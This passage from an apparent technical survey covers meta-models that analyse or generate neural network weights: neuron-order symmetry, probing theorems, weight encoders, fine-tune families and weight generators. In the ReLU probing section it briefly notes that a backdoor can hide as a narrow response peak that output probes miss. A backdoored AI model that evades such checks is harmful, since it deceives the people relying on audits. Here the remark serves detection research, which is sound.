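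A small case shows what can go wrong in the second row. Take two networks with hidden layers of four neurons, whose weights between those layers are

- (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1) in one network
- (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0, 1) in the other

The first matrix has rank 2 and the second has rank 3, so no reordering turns one into the other. But every row and column in both sums to 2. If the neurons within each layer are otherwise identical, equivariant layers built on row sums, column sums and totals can't distinguish the two networks, however many we stack. The networks also compute the same function, because every neuron in the second layer receives twice the value that each neuron in the first layer outputs. Failing to distinguish them therefore doesn't affect predictions of accuracy.

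If all the biases in a layer differ, a meta-model can put the neurons in a standard order by sorting them by bias. The paper uses this to prove the positive results. Trained biases are rarely exactly equal, but storing weights at very low precision makes ties more likely. The theorem also doesn't limit the size of the meta-model. Sorting is unstable when two biases are close, so a meta-model that relied on it might have to be very large or hard to train.

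Meta-models that edit a network usually return one of the same size, which may be too small for the new function. The paper instead proposes returning several networks and averaging their outputs. In the test, each base model encoded a picture of a handwritten digit by mapping positions to brightness, and the meta-model had to thicken the strokes. Returning eight networks instead of one lowered a graph network's mean squared error from 0.0196 to 0.0106, compared with 0.0160 for the best earlier method.

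### Probing the network with inputs

A probing method feeds chosen inputs, called probes, to the base model and makes its prediction from the outputs instead of the weights. Reordering the hidden neurons doesn't change these outputs. The method can also learn its probes during training.

*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves that for many networks, a limited number of outputs determines the whole function. The theorem covers analytic networks, whose nonlinear functions have a convergent power series around every point, as tanh and SiLU do. If the architecture has q weights and biases, almost any 2q + 1 probes are enough, in the sense that two networks that agree on all of them agree on every input. The reasoning resembles the rule that n + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree n.

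We need far fewer probes if we also read the hidden neurons' values. If the nonlinear function is analytic, non-polynomial and never gives the same output for two inputs, as with tanh, one more probe than the width of the widest layer (counting inputs and outputs) is enough for almost all weight settings. We can undo the nonlinear function, which leaves linear equations for each neuron's incoming weights and bias, and solve them layer by layer. A tanh version of the digit classifier with 26,506 weights and biases would need 53,013 probes if we read only its outputs, but 785 if we also read its hidden values. This second theorem does not cover GELU and SiLU, because they can give the same output for two different inputs. If we read each neuron's value before the nonlinear function is applied, we would not have to undo it.

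For ReLU networks, no finite set of probes is enough. Suppose the probes are 0, 0.5 and 1. The network

ReLU(x − 0.1) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.2) + ReLU(x − 0.3)

gives 0 at all three, but it gives 0.1 at x = 0.2. A similar network with its peak at 0.7 gives the same three outputs. Sarangi and colleagues show that enough random probes still determine a ReLU network approximately, in the sense that any other network that agrees on them is close to it on average. But a small average error can hide a large error on rare inputs. A backdoor can behave like the peak in this network, so output probes alone are a poor way to rule one out. The hidden values give more information here: at x = 0.5 the three neurons have the values 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which cancel only in the output.

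Hidden values still come in an arbitrary order, but this is easier to handle than it is with weights. Reordering the neurons in one layer reorders only that layer's list of values, whereas the rows and columns of a weight matrix depend on the order of neurons in two layers. Sarangi and colleagues' HiddenProbe applies a model that ignores order to each layer's values and then combines the results.

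The table compares results from Sarangi and colleagues and from *Interfaces and Modules*. The first two tasks are to identify the digit or item of clothing in a picture that a small network encodes. The third is to rank CIFAR-10 classifiers by accuracy.

| Method | Input to the method | Digits | Clothing | Ranking (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant layers (Zhou and colleagues) | Weights | 79.1% | 68.9% | 0.934 |
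| ScaleGMN, a graph network that also handles rescaling | Weights | 96.6% | 80.8% | 0.941 |
| Universal Weight Encoder (*Interfaces and Modules*) | Weights | 98.2% | 85.3% | 0.933 |
| ProbeGen | Outputs | 98.4% | 87.7% | 0.957 |
| HiddenProbe | Outputs and hidden values | 98.6% | 88.6% | 0.965 |

Probing did best on all three tasks, but the tasks suit it because they depend only on the function a network computes. Enough probes of a network that encodes a picture reproduce the picture, and a network's accuracy is also determined by its function. Output probes cannot detect differences, such as in the size of the weights, between networks that compute the same function.

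### Reading larger networks

Most meta-models have worked on networks that are tiny by today's standards. A graph with one node per neuron needs a lot of memory, especially if every node can exchange information with every other. The Universal Weight Encoder instead groups all the coordinates that have to be reordered in the same way. A program finds these groups from the network's code. GPT-2 small has 301 groups, whereas a graph of a transformer with 85 million parameters has about 84,000 neuron nodes.

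*Interfaces and Modules* tested the encoder on 1,200 image transformers with between 0.11 and 9.1 million parameters. One version, trained only on networks with up to 2.12 million parameters, ranked networks with 2.8 to 9.1 million parameters by their average loss. Its τ within each architecture was 0.75, compared with 0.58 for the best other method. Each result comes from a single training run. All methods used the same learning rate, so the others might have done better with learning rates of their own.

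The encoder also completed training steps on GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. This test used random weights and made-up labels, so it shows only that the calculation fits on one 80-gigabyte processor. The program that groups the coordinates does not accept rotary embeddings, which rules out models such as Llama.

### Families of fine-tunes

A meta-model for large networks can avoid much of the ordering problem by taking as input only fine-tunes of one base model, because fine-tuning normally preserves neuron order. *Learning on Model Weights Using Tree Experts* (Horwitz et al., 2025) takes this approach, with a separate meta-model for each tree, which consists of a base model and the models fine-tuned from it.

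Atkinson's classifiers are a partial example, because they share their early layers but not the order of their retrained neurons. A meta-model for one family cannot be expected to work on another, and it could give wrong results if a model's neurons are shuffled.

Many fine-tunes store only a low-rank change to each weight matrix, factored into two thin matrices. Multiplying the two removes the arbitrary choice of internal coordinates, as it does for an attention head's query and key weights. The rows and columns of the product keep the base model's order.

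### Generating new weights

Some models produce weights instead of predictions. DeepWeightFlow, the generator of Gupta and colleagues, learns to turn random numbers into the weights of a working network. Training takes a random list x₀ and the weights x₁ of a trained network, and mixes them:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, with t between 0 and 1

The generator receives the mixture (with a little noise added) and t, and learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀. To generate a network, it starts from new random numbers and follows the predicted directions in small steps.

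Neuron order matters because the best prediction is an average over the many networks that could have produced the same mixture. If those networks' neurons are in unrelated orders, the average points toward a blend of mismatched neurons. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared generators trained on 100 networks with and without first matching the networks' neurons. They also varied the width of the generator's hidden layers.

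| Generated network | Accuracy of originals | Generator width | With matching | Without matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, handwritten digits | 96.3% | 512 | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| MLP, handwritten digits | 96.3% | 64 | 57.8% | 25.5% |
| Image transformer, CIFAR-10 | 83.3% | 384 | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| Image transformer, CIFAR-10 | 83.3% | 128 | 69.1% | 41.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 1,024 | 93.6% | 93.5% |
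| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 128 | 58.0% | 47.6% |

Matching helped small generators but made almost no difference to large ones. The small generators' results varied between generated networks, with standard deviations of up to 37 percentage points. The largest networks were 118-million-parameter versions of the language model BERT that predicted review ratings. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.791 with the true ratings with matching and 0.788 without it, compared with 0.790 for the originals.

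A large generator might do well without matching because it stays close to individual training networks. Gupta and colleagues checked for copying by comparing which images the digit classifiers got wrong. They found that the generated networks differed from the originals even when they added noise to the originals' weights.

The question is harder to settle for ResNet-18 and BERT. To save memory, the generator represents these networks by the main directions in which the training networks differ. One hundred networks differ in at most 99 directions, so every generated network is a weighted combination of the originals, with coefficients that add up to 1 but can be negative. Combining unmatched networks in roughly equal parts usually produces a network with low accuracy. The generated ResNet-18 networks have high accuracy even without matching, which suggests that each one stays close to one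 original.

Other generators handle the symmetry during training. Piven and colleagues built equivariance into theirs, so it needs no matching. In *Text2Weight*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on reordered copies and penalized it whenever reordering its input did not reorder its output in the same way. Given a text description of 8 to 32 image classes, it generates the last part of a classifier for them. These classifiers averaged 73.6% accuracy on new combinations of classes.

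The generated part is a 512 × 16 matrix followed by a 16 × 512 matrix, with no nonlinear function between them. Reordering neurons therefore accounts for only a small part of the freedom to change these weights while keeping the product of the two matrices the same. Generating the product itself would remove all of this freedom.
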